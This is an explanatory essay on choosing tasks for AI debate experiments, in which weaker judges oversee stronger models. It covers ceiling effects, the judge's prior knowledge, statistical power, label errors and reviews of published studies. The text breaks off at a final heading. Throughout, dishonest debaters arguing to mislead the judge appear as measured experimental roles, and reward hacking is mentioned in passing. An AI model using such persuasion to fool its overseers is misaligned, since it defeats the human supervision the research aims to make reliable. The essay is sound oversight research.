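# Choosing Debate Tasks That Debaters Can Answer and Judges Cannot

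## What a debate experiment tests and which questions can test it

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers commonly use human feedback to teach a model what people want, but this works only while people can tell good output from bad. When they can't, a second system might help by pointing out flaws in the first one's output.

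Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, somebody asks where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller hadn't thought of either point but can weigh both once the debaters raise them. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that holds, training debaters to win also trains them to be honest, and afterwards a user can ask the trained system for its answer without staging a debate.

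Irving and colleagues backed this up with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. In the analogy, a fast procedure *H* that checks simple statements replaces the human. Working alone on a question *q*, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If one system supplies a supporting argument *x* for *H* to check, *H* can settle problems in NP, where the answer is yes if some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true. With an opponent, *x* also has to survive every possible reply *y*. If the two sides take more turns as questions get longer, *H* can settle problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that *H* never errs in checking the last step, neither of which is guaranteed with real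 models and people.

Debate experiments test whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system. The judge, who may be a person or a model, stands in for a human overseeing a more capable AI. Much of the experimental work involves no training. For instance, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had existing models debate and measured how often the judge decided correctly, as a proxy for how good a training signal the verdicts would make.

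### Known answers in place of unknown ones

People want such a system for questions whose answers nobody can mark. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) describes the aim as getting language models to reliably answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer, and gives the example of proposing candidate drug molecules for a new disease. An experiment on questions like that would produce verdicts that nobody could score. Julian Michael raises the same difficulty in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, saying that researchers want to know that they are doing better on tasks where they don't know what better means.

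Experimenters use questions whose answers they already have, and they keep those answers from the judge. Ground truth is the answer that the experimenters treat as correct. It may come from an exam's answer key, a set of test cases for a computer program, or specialists who checked the question. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose programming problems and logic puzzles so that they could check the judge's verdicts against the ground truth. They leave open whether their findings carry over to fuzzier work that no program can check, such as designing experiments.

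Most of the difficulties in choosing debate tasks come from using questions with trustworthy answers. If somebody can answer a question, the judge may be able to answer it too. If the judge is a language model, the question may even have appeared in its training data.

A judge who answers 80% of questions correctly after reading debates might have scored 80% without them, so the score alone doesn't show whether the debates helped. It needs to be compared with the judge's unaided accuracy, which is the share of questions the judge answers correctly with no debate and no adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) explains that without some record of what judges believed beforehand, nobody can separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already knew.

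The other usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to earn high ratings. Their consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Comparing debate with consultancy isolates what an opponent contributes. It doesn't show whether the judge needed any help, because a judge can do better with debate than with consultancy and still do worse than alone. Kenton and colleagues concede that an adviser who is wrong half the time is probably an easy baseline to beat.

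### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed the general design behind these experiments. Researchers choose tasks on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for methods that let the weaker group reach the stronger group's judgments. The design is called sandwiching because the model sits between the two groups. Medical advice is the standard example. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than a layperson, along with a good deal of debunked research and internet chatter. People with no medical training try to get only sound advice from the model without consulting a doctor or a textbook, and doctors then assess the result.

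Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into an experimental programme. The non-experts understand the task but lack some knowledge or skill that it requires. The model has most of what the task requires but can't be relied on to use it well. The experts have the knowledge and act in good faith, but they take no part until the non-experts believe they have succeeded, and then they check the result. This puts the non-experts in the position people would be in with a more capable AI, except that the experts can catch mistakes.

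In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an answer key, a simplification that Kenton and colleagues later adopted for debate. They also found that sandwiching can easily fail because some non-experts do better than the model. Five people worked on each of two question sets. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, one person scored 84% unaided while the others scored 57%. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories answered under a time limit, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both high scorers beat the model's best result. The researchers excluded them from the analysis because people who outperform the model can't show whether its help makes up for missing knowledge.

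In a debate experiment, the judge stands in for the non-expert and the debaters stand in for the model. Michael and colleagues call their study a variant of sandwiching, with human debaters in the role of a future AI.

Cotra argues that success in sandwiching experiments is some evidence about systems that surpass every expert, because a method that works in several domains, and for people at several levels of ability, has no particular reason to stop working when the model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This is a reasonable bet but not much more, and supporting it takes results across ability gaps of different sizes, not one experiment at one gap. The gap may also be of the wrong kind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, the judge and the stronger model it supervised had similar architectures and training data, and a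 human supervising a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

### Three conditions on a question

A question can show whether debate helps only if the judge cannot answer it alone and at least one debater can find the right answer and support it. The judge must also be able to follow the argument well enough to tell real support from false support that looks convincing.

Suppose two copies of a model that is good at chemistry debate how many stereoisomers 2,3-dichlorobutane has. One argues for three and the other for four. Stereoisomers are forms of a molecule with the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. The right answer is three. Each of the two middle carbon atoms can take a left-handed or a right-handed arrangement, which makes four combinations, but the molecule's two halves are identical, so the left-right form turned end over end is the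 right-left form, and the two count as one.

A chemistry professor judging the debate would give the correct answer, three, both before and after hearing the arguments. Even an excellent debate could not raise the professor's score, because it was already at the maximum, a problem known as a ceiling effect.

A ten-year-old judge guesses, and is right about half the time. In the debate, the honest debater explains that the molecule's two halves are identical. The dishonest debater replies that they can't be, because chemists number one carbon 2 and the other 3. The numbers are only a labelling convention, but the child can't know that and sides with whoever sounds surer. Accuracy stays near 50%, or falls below it if the dishonest debater is more persuasive. This floor effect hides any benefit debate could have for a better-prepared judge.

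The question can test debate if the judge is a first-year student who has learned the doubling rule and remembers that it has exceptions, but can't say whether this is one. On hearing the argument from symmetry, the student can draw the two disputed forms, rotate one drawing and see that they match. The question no longer works if the debaters are replaced by a small model that can apply only the doubling rule. The debater defending three insists that some of the forms are identical but can't say which, the other recites the rule, and the student picks four. Someone reading the results might conclude that debate misleads students, but this is another floor effect, caused this time by neither debater being able to give the symmetry argument.

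A debate experiment can show no gain because the judge already knew the answers, the debaters were weak, or the judge could not evaluate their arguments. The judge's unaided accuracy is enough to detect the first problem. Detecting the second requires measuring how often the debaters solve the questions on their own, and Elasky and colleagues report that figure for both debaters and judges. The third is harder to detect from scores. Low judge accuracy with capable debaters suggests it, but to be sure, someone has to read the transcripts and see whether the judge tested the debaters' claims or merely repeated them.

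The debate proposal depends on arguments being easier for a judge to follow than to invent. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow it down to one inference, which the judge may be able to check even without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can do this reliably. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest, as an intuition rather than a result, that debate may make up for the limits of judges above a certain level of ability and amplify the biases of judges below it. Bowman states a firmer limit. The version of debate that Bowman's group studies doesn't work if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

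The conditions also conflict with one another. A harder question makes the judge less likely to know the answer, but it also makes the debaters less likely to find it and the judge less likely to follow their arguments. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe a similar tension in training, between tasks so simple that ordinary human feedback is enough and tasks so complex that current systems never get started. Whether a question is suitable also depends on who is debating and who is judging. The chemistry question works when a student judges strong debaters but fails when the same student judges weak ones, so a question set that suited one year's models may be useless with the next year's.

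### Capability gap and information gap

Experimenters can create a gap between debaters and judge in two ways. In a capability gap, the debaters can work out more than the judge from the same material, as with the professor and the schoolchild looking at the same formula. In an information gap, the debaters have material that the judge cannot see, such as a story or a page of laboratory results. Irving and colleagues chose an information gap for their first experiment because few systems in 2018 outperformed people at anything suitable; in their words, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". The literature doesn't always keep the two apart. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, write of a "capability gap" where the judge could not read the story. The distinction matters because debate may help in different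 ways. With a hidden text, part of any benefit may come from debaters retrieving the relevant passage, as Elasky and colleagues point out, which is different from helping a judge check reasoning that the judge can already see. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap should ideally come from differences in several abilities and not from hidden information alone, since future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as in factual knowledge. But Shah and colleagues note that a less capable model used as a judge may be so poor at reasoning about arguments that its verdicts are mostly noise, whereas hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact.

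Researchers can control the gap between debaters and judge in four main ways. They can test what the judge already knows and remove the questions it can answer. They can hide a source text from the judge. They can generate synthetic tasks from their own rules, which lets them know the right answers and set the difficulty. Or they can keep the questions as they are and pair strong debaters with a weaker judge.

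## How known answers shrink or reverse the measured effect

All four methods limit how many answers the judge already knows. Arithmetic shows how badly known answers can distort a result and how fast the distortion grows as judges improve.

### A model of two-option questions

Many debate experiments use questions with two options, one right and one wrong. For example, when Kenton and colleagues took questions from a multiple-choice exam, they kept the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer.

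Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. Half the guesses come out right, so

unaided accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = (1 + *k*)/2.

A judge who scores 90% therefore knows 80% of the answers and has guessed another 10% correctly.

The judge then reads a debate on every question. Let *r* be the share of the unknown questions that the judge gets right after the debate. If the debates are useless, *r* is 0.5. Let *c* be the share of the known questions on which the dishonest debater talks the judge out of the right answer. Accuracy after debate is *k*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *k*)*r*, and subtracting unaided accuracy leaves

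gain = (1 − *k*)(*r* − 1/2) − *kc*.

The first term is the help that debate gives on unknown questions, and it shrinks as *k* grows because fewer questions are unknown. The second term is the damage on known questions, which grows with *k*.

With *r* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.05, the debates are good. They raise the judge's accuracy on the unknown questions from 50% to 75% and make the judge get only one in twenty known questions wrong. The last column of the table gives the number of questions an experimenter would need to detect the effect reliably, using the formula below.

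| Share known (*k*) | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy after debate | Gain in points | Questions needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 79% | +19 | about 90 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% | +10 | about 250 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 91% | +1 | about 13,500 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 93% | −2 | about 2,200 |

The debates are equally good in every row. The gain reaches zero at *k* = (*r* − 1/2)/(*r* − 1/2 + *c*), about 0.83 here, or an unaided accuracy of about 92%. Above that point debate makes that judge less accurate on those questions, and anyone planning to use it there should leave it out. But the result doesn't measure how debate affects judges who don't know the answers. The crossing point is also sensitive to *c*. It falls at an unaided accuracy of 86% if the dishonest debater succeeds on one known question in ten, and at 98% if it succeeds on one in a hundred.

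The same arithmetic explains how debate can easily beat consultancy yet barely beat giving the judge no help. Suppose *k* is 0.8, and a consultant leaves the judge guessing on unknown questions and talks the judge out of the right answer on 20% of the known ones. The judge scores 74% with the consultant and 91% with debate. Of the 17-point difference, 12 points come from questions the judge already knew, where debate misled the judge less often than the consultant did.

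### Real judges near the ceiling

Carro and colleagues asked the same judges the same questions before and after debate, using 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Five commercial language models were 85% to 93% accurate before debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only statistically significant gain. Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

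Headroom explains part of this contrast between people and models, since the people had 59 points to gain and the commercial models had between 7 and 15. But it doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Under the model described above, Gemma could answer about 45% of the questions without guessing at the start. Even if the debates didn't improve its accuracy on the rest, it must have switched to the wrong answer on more than half of these. Gemma seems unable to tell a good argument from a bad one, so an easier question set is not the main problem.

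A pair of scores also can't show how much the debates helped the judge and how much they misled it. Claude Sonnet 4's fall is consistent with *r* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.19, which would mean the judge learned a good deal from the debates but was also often misled. It is equally consistent with *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.09, which would mean the judge learned nothing from them. Distinguishing these cases requires tracking individual questions.

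### How many questions a small gain needs

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. In an unpaired test, the judge answers one batch of questions alone and reads debates on a separate batch of the same size. Each batch, or arm, needs roughly

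*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

questions to detect a change in accuracy from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The constant 7.85 follows from the chosen power and risk. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences are very expensive. Scores also vary less near the ceiling, which offsets a little of the cost. Even so, moving from *k* = 0.2 to *k* = 0.8 raises the requirement from about 90 questions per arm to about 13,500. A loss of two points at *k* = 0.9 needs only 2,200, so a fairly large study of a very knowledgeable judge is more likely to detect the harm than a study of a slightly less knowledgeable one is to detect the benefit.

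Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions per task and pooled tasks of the same type before testing for significance. Their five closed question sets, in which judge and debaters see the same material, total 640 questions. By the formula above, 640 questions per arm give 80% power to detect a rise of about four points from 90%. With 128 per arm, the rise would have to be about eight points for the same power.

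Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that their study of human judges needed at least 200 participants, assuming a medium-sized effect. That assumption is reasonable for judges who start near 50%, but it gets harder to justify as the starting score rises, because judges have less room to improve.

Pairing helps somewhat. In a paired test, the judge answers each question before and after the debate, so differences in difficulty between two batches no longer add noise. Take 1,000 questions with *k* = 0.8. Before the debates, the judge gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The debates correct 75 of the wrong answers, but 65 right answers become wrong. The judge knew 40 of those, and the other 25 were lucky guesses that the debate failed to confirm. The total is now 910. McNemar's test, which Carro and colleagues used for their before-and-after comparisons, uses only the verdicts that changed and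 checks whether 75 corrections exceed 65 losses by more than chance would produce. The difference is far from significant. Reaching 80% power would take about 11,000 questions, or about 7,000 if the debates never turned a lucky guess into a wrong answer.

Those numbers are still very large. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) collected every usable high-school and college question from five science and mathematics subjects in MMLU and had 1,746. Asking a judge the same questions many times doesn't solve the problem, because it averages out the judge's randomness without adding questions.

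The paired record is more useful for testing whether debate helps on the questions the judge missed. Under the model's assumptions, every wrong first answer was a guess, so the share of them that debate corrects is an estimate of *r*. In the example, debate corrects 75 out of 100, which is clearly above the 50 that a judge would correct by guessing again after a useless debate. An experiment far too small to detect the net gain can therefore detect this benefit.

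### Wrong labels

So far a perfect judge scores 100%. If the answer key marks the distractor as right on 5% of the questions, a perfect judge scores 95%, and no method of supervision can honestly do better. A judge with true accuracy *a* scores

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

when a share *e* of the labels is wrong, because the judge's own mistakes sometimes agree with the key's. It follows that label errors multiply every true gain by 1 − 2*e*. With 5% of labels wrong, the rise from 90% to 91% becomes a rise from 86% to 86.9%. The gain has shrunk by only a tenth, but the number of questions per arm goes from about 13,500 to about 22,700.

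Label errors are also concentrated in the questions that matter most, those where the judge disagrees with the answer key. When a judge with a true accuracy of 90% disagrees with such a key, the key is wrong about a third of the time. For a judge at 98%, it is wrong about 70% of the time. When the key is wrong, an honest debater who argues well for the true answer lowers the measured score, and a dishonest one who wins raises it. Cutting a four-option question down to two may also remove the true answer, leaving the debaters to argue over two wrong ones.

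Harder questions are the obvious way to avoid the ceiling, but they tend to have less reliable labels. Hase and colleagues cite an estimated expert accuracy of 89.8% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures don't give the label error rates, because experts also make mistakes. Still, experts disagree with the GPQA answer key on more than a quarter of the questions, which is some reason to doubt the key.

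It is safer to estimate the highest attainable score than to assume it is 100%. Michael and colleagues estimated it at 92.5%, and judges who read debates between people scored 84%. That score is 80% of the way from chance to the estimated maximum, but only 68% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

### When the debaters don't know either

A low *k* doesn't help if the debaters know no more than the judge. When Kenton and colleagues had their debater model, Gemini Pro 1.5, answer the closed questions directly, it chose correctly on 84% of them. On two-option questions, that corresponds to knowing 68% of the answers and guessing the rest, so on roughly a third of the questions neither debater reliably knew which side was right.

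To add this to the model, suppose that the debaters know a share *K* of the answers, including everything the judge knows. Suppose also that the judge does no better than chance on a question that neither side knows. If *s* is the judge's accuracy on the questions that only the debaters know, then

gain = (*K* − *k*)(*s* − 1/2) − *kc*.

The gain from debate depends on the difference between what the debaters know and what the judge knows. If a judge's unaided accuracy is 75%, *k* is 0.5. With *K* = 0.68, *s* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.05, debate adds two points to that accuracy. It would add ten if the debaters knew every answer. Even if debate never misled the judge and the judge always recognised the better argument, these debaters could raise accuracy only to 84%, a gain of nine points rather than the 25 needed for a perfect score.

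When debaters and judge know exactly the same things, the first term disappears and debate can only do harm. Elasky and colleagues found results consistent with this on programming and logic tasks, in which one model proposes an answer and a critic attacks it. Debate significantly outperformed consultancy in three of five model pairings, and in those three the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate had no measurable effect in the other two. The critic's advantage was not enough, because the judge also had to check the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate had no effect, judges checked much less often after the critic spoke.

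### Performance gap recovered

A one-point gain is half the possible improvement when two points were available, but only a fortieth when forty were. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the gain by the headroom, the number of points available.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the ratio, which they call performance gap recovered, for an experiment in training. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, making some mistakes. They then trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its score served as the ceiling. The ratio is

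(score with weak labels − score of the weak model) / (ceiling − score of the weak model).

The performance gap recovered equals 0 if the larger model does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would when trained on correct labels. Across a set of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) applied the formula to debates about a text hidden from the judge. The lower end is the judge's accuracy without the text, and the upper end is the same judge's accuracy after reading it. Debate recovered about 60% of the difference. Hiding a text gives both ends a clear meaning, but on closed questions the judge already sees everything, so there is no natural upper end and the experimenter has to choose one.

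The choice of ceiling can decide the result when headroom is small, but hardly matters when headroom is large. If debate raises a judge's accuracy from 90% to 91%, it has recovered 10% of the gap to a ceiling of 100%. The share recovered is 20% if label errors lower the ceiling to 95%, and 50% if the limit is the debaters' own accuracy of, say, 92%.

Sampling error grows in the same way. With 500 questions in each arm of an unpaired test, the gain at *k* = 0.8 has a margin of error of about ±3.6 points. Dividing by the 10 points of headroom gives a recovered share from −26% to 46%. At *k* = 0.2 the margin is larger, about ±5.6 points, but the headroom is 40 points, so the range is a usable 34% to 61%. Both ranges are slightly too narrow because they treat the headroom as known, when the experimenter has estimated it from the same noisy baseline.

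The ratio is meaningless if the baseline exceeds the ceiling. If a judge scores 91% alone and 89% after debate, and the measured ceiling is 90%, the ratio shows 200% of the gap recovered even though the judge got worse. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid in such cases and leaves entries blank for two of its four question sets in one pairing of models. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the training experiment with open models, had a milder version of the problem. On four of its 25 datasets, the weak model, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1, and the researchers dropped those datasets from the later analysis.

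Hase and colleagues used a similar ratio to compare training on easy questions with training on hard ones. They estimated its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the results, recalculating the ratio for each and measuring how much it varies. Burns and colleagues had used the weak model's score as the baseline. Hase and colleagues used the strong model's unsupervised score instead, because a strong model with no supervision may already beat a weak model with plenty of it. The equivalent precaution in a debate experiment is to use the judge's unaided accuracy as the baseline and to report the raw gain and the headroom beside the ratio.

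### Task skill and general ability

The share of known answers changes whenever a stronger model takes over as judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple curve for how skill at a particular task depends on general ability. Below some level of general ability *g*₁, a player can't do the task at all, and small improvements make no difference. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, skill rises in a straight line. Above *g*₂ it is flat again, because the player already does the task as well as possible. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, whatever their general ability.

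Both quantities are in Elo points, a chess rating scale on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. The general ability ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

The first test by Engels and colleagues was a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always win, since the opponent can reach only 17 to 20. By the same reasoning, saying 11 guarantees reaching 16, 6 guarantees 11, and 1 guarantees 6. The researchers asked language models to write programs that play the game, then had the programs play each other. The ratings followed the predicted curve, which is flat for the weakest models, rises, and flattens again for models that found the winning strategy. Some weaker models did not fit the curve.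 The researchers suggest that Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect which style of answer people like.

Question sets wear out as successive generations of judges climb the slope and reach the upper flat part.

Engels and colleagues then rated models as judges and as debaters, using 20 questions from each of four sets. On three of the sets, judges with higher general ability won more often, while debaters' ratings stayed about level. They take this as promising for debate. The result is weaker than it looks because the ratings don't subtract the judges' unaided accuracy. In the table above, accuracy after debate rises from 79% to 91% as *k* increases from 0.2 to 0.8, while the gain from debate falls from 19 points to one. One would expect better-informed judges to win more often even if debate were contributing less and less.

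On the fourth set, BoolQ, the ratings of both judges and debaters were mostly flat. BoolQ pairs each yes-or-no question with a short article, and Kenton and colleagues note that the article may be unnecessary. Judges who could answer without it would be on the upper flat part. This explanation is plausible, but 20 questions are too few to establish it.

### Partial knowledge and confident errors

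Real judges don't divide questions neatly into known and unknown. A judge with an unaided accuracy of 80% might know 60% of the answers and guess the rest. Another judge with the same accuracy might have partial knowledge of every question and an 80% chance of getting each one right. The second judge has no fully known answers that a debate could make it get wrong, and a good argument might improve its accuracy on every question. Carro and colleagues found a hint of this in people. Judges with low confidence before the debate improved by about four points more than confident ones, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant in their sample.

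The values of *r* and *c* also depend on the debaters and the judge. More persuasive debaters may raise both. Replacing a weaker judge with a stronger one raises *k*, but the questions that remain unknown are harder and the judge may also be better at weighing arguments, so *r* could move either way. The table is therefore a better guide to the effect of giving the same judge easier questions than to the effect of using a stronger judge.

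The model's more serious omission is confident errors. The human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues started at 41%, below chance, which the model can produce only if *k* is negative. About half of the participants were not guessing, because the researchers had arranged for them to hold a false belief about the topic.

They also gave language models true or false beliefs through the instructions that precede a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed after debate, going from 52% to 51%. But it rose from 91% to 93% for judges with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% for judges with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% with false beliefs, but was still usually wrong. Beliefs that come from an instruction may be unusually hard to change, since the model may just be following the instruction. Even so, false beliefs seem harder to correct than guesses.

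Adding a share *m* of questions on which the judge is confidently wrong changes unaided accuracy to (1 + *k* − *m*)/2. If debate corrects a share *t* of those errors, then

gain = (1 − *k* − *m*)(*r* − 1/2) + *mt* − *kc*.

Two judges who both score 80% alone can gain different amounts from debate, even with *r* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.05 for both, as before. One knows 60% of the answers, guesses the rest, and gains seven points. The other knows 75%, is confidently wrong about 15%, and guesses on 10%. If debate corrects one in ten of its confident errors, this judge gains a quarter of a point. An experimenter can't distinguish these judges by unaided accuracy alone and would also need to know, for each question, how firmly each judge held its answer before the debate.

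## Weak-judge studies on MMLU and similar question sets

By the end of 2024, several groups had tested debate on ordinary exam questions, using a language model as judge and hiding no information from it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the effects in such experiments as small or null. Many of the judges could answer most of the questions alone, so their prior knowledge is a likely explanation, although it accounts for some of the results much better than others.

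### Early attempts with GPT-4

The team that found debate helpful when the story was hidden from the judge had first tested it on questions that the judge could read in full. They used GPT-4 both to argue for two of the answers and to judge the debate, on ten question sets including MMLU. The judge did worse than a single GPT-4 on every set except TruthfulQA, whose questions often lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The single-model baseline was hard to beat because the team used the best score from several prompting methods for each set.

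GPT-4 scored above 70% unaided on the question sets the researchers tried first. They then turned to GPQA, where GPT-4 scored below 40%. Debate failed again, this time because the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively. In a third attempt, Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4. On MMLU it did no better than it did alone, and the researchers suspected that it couldn't weigh the arguments.

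In an online discussion of the published work, another researcher objected that hidden stories are a narrow test, because judge and debaters may be equally clever and differ only in what they have read. The researcher thought it would be more natural to use physics questions with nothing hidden from the judge, make a notably weaker model the judge, and take that model's own answers as the baseline. A suitable judge was hard to find, because GPT-3.5 was probably too weak to make sense of a debate, while Claude and GPT-4 were too close to the best available debaters to show much of an effect.

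One of the experimenters largely agreed. Judging seemed to need a model of about GPT-4's ability. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, the transcript mostly added noise on question sets where it already did well, and the debaters had no valid arguments to offer on sets where it did badly. The experimenter gave these failures little weight because the team had spent only a few weeks on them, but said it would be evidence against debate if GPT-4 gained nothing from debates between next-generation models on tasks where those models did far better than GPT-4 alone. Elasky and colleagues came closer to running this test in 2026, with weaker judges able to see both the problem and the proposed answer.

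### Nine question sets and four judges

Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested judges of several strengths. Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest model, was the debater in the main experiment. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The team sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets and made about five million model calls.

Each debate had three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote arguments of up to 150 words, and neither saw the other's new argument until the next round. Pro 1.5 wrote four drafts of each argument and picked the most persuasive. The judge then read the transcript and answered without writing out any reasoning.

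Five of the nine sets were closed. For MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA, the researchers paired the right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. They left out MMLU's business ethics questions, which lack clearly right answers. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the options were two short programs written by Gemini Pro 1.0, one producing the right answer and the other a wrong one. PrOntoQA consists of logic puzzles about an invented world, and its options were a valid chain of reasoning and a copy with the statements negated.

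On three further sets, QuALITY, BoolQ and a second version of GPQA, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. For GPQA, this text was an expert's explanation of the right answer. The ninth set, MMMU, has college-level questions with images, and only Pro 1.5 could judge it.

Debate beat consultancy on the closed sets. Against the judge's own unaided answers, it did much less well:

| Judge | Closed sets: debate compared with no help | Hidden-text sets: debate compared with no help |
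|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse | no better |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) | better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) | better |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | worse | better |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues set aside Gemma because it was too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Pro 1.5 because it was judging copies of itself. They treated the other two judges as the most informative and concluded that debate had a small benefit or none.

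Even the GPT-3.5 result may be due to chance. If debate had no effect on any of the four judges, there would still be about a 14% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.037 or lower, assuming the four tests are independent. The result for Pro 1.0 is also weak evidence that debate does nothing. With 640 questions per arm and an unaided accuracy of 75%, an unpaired test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 6.5 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues used a paired test, which is somewhat more sensitive but could easily have missed a gain of three or four points.

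In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the study found no positive results for debate on tasks like GPQA and MMLU, and calls this a little disappointing. The published tests pool all five closed sets, so they can't show whether debate helped on GPQA or MMLU individually.

The hidden-text column shows that three of the four judges could use a debate well when they needed one, so a general inability to follow debates can't explain why they gained little on the closed sets. The hidden-text debates were easier to follow, though, because debaters quoted passages and software told the judge whether each passage really appeared in the text. Nothing comparable verifies a step in a chemistry argument. Gemma, the fourth judge, failed on both kinds of task, which suggests that it couldn't use debates at all. Every judge, though a weak model, did better reading the text itself than judging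 a debate about it between two strong models.

The two versions of GPQA offer a cleaner comparison than the pooled results. The judge sees only the question and two answers in both versions, so it should be equally accurate on each without help. The versions differ in what the debaters know. If debate helped on one version and not the other, the judge's prior knowledge couldn't be the reason. Kenton and colleagues plot the two versions separately but don't test the difference between them.

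They also tried to rule out faults in the set-up. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one, using a first draft instead of the best of four, and having the debaters speak in turn made little difference. Giving the judge six worked examples didn't consistently help, and asking it to reason before answering often hurt. The finding about rounds is the most worrying for the theory behind debate, because neither debater has seen the other's argument in the first round. If one round works as well as three, the judges got nothing measurable from rebuttals.

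Another analysis suggests that the judges were relying on their own knowledge. Kenton and colleagues had five debaters of different strengths argue with Pro 1.5 as the judge. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on the hidden-text sets but made little difference on the closed sets. The researchers attribute this to a judge depending more on debaters for information it can't get any other way.

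### Letting the adviser choose a side

Making a consultant defend the wrong answer half the time is unrealistic, because in real use a model would normally recommend its own answer. Kenton and colleagues approximated real use by keeping only the cases in which the consultant was assigned the answer that Pro 1.5 would have chosen itself. On the closed sets, that answer was right 84% of the time.

They analysed the debates in the same way, treating the debater who defended Pro 1.5's preferred answer as the one who had chosen a side. On the closed sets, the weaker judges were less accurate with debate than with the freely choosing consultant, and the strongest judge did about equally well with both. A weak judge can score 84% by always believing such a consultant, so on these questions trusting the stronger model worked better for a weak judge than judging a debate between two copies of it.

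The comparison reverses on the questions where Pro 1.5 preferred the wrong answer. Judges with a consultant mostly accepted the mistake, while judges with a debate caught it much more often. These questions matter most if the verdicts serve as a training signal, because rewarding a model for its mistakes would teach it to repeat them. Debate therefore has a real advantage that the 84% score doesn't reflect, although it also led the weaker judges to reject right answers more often.

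### Replication on grade-school mathematics

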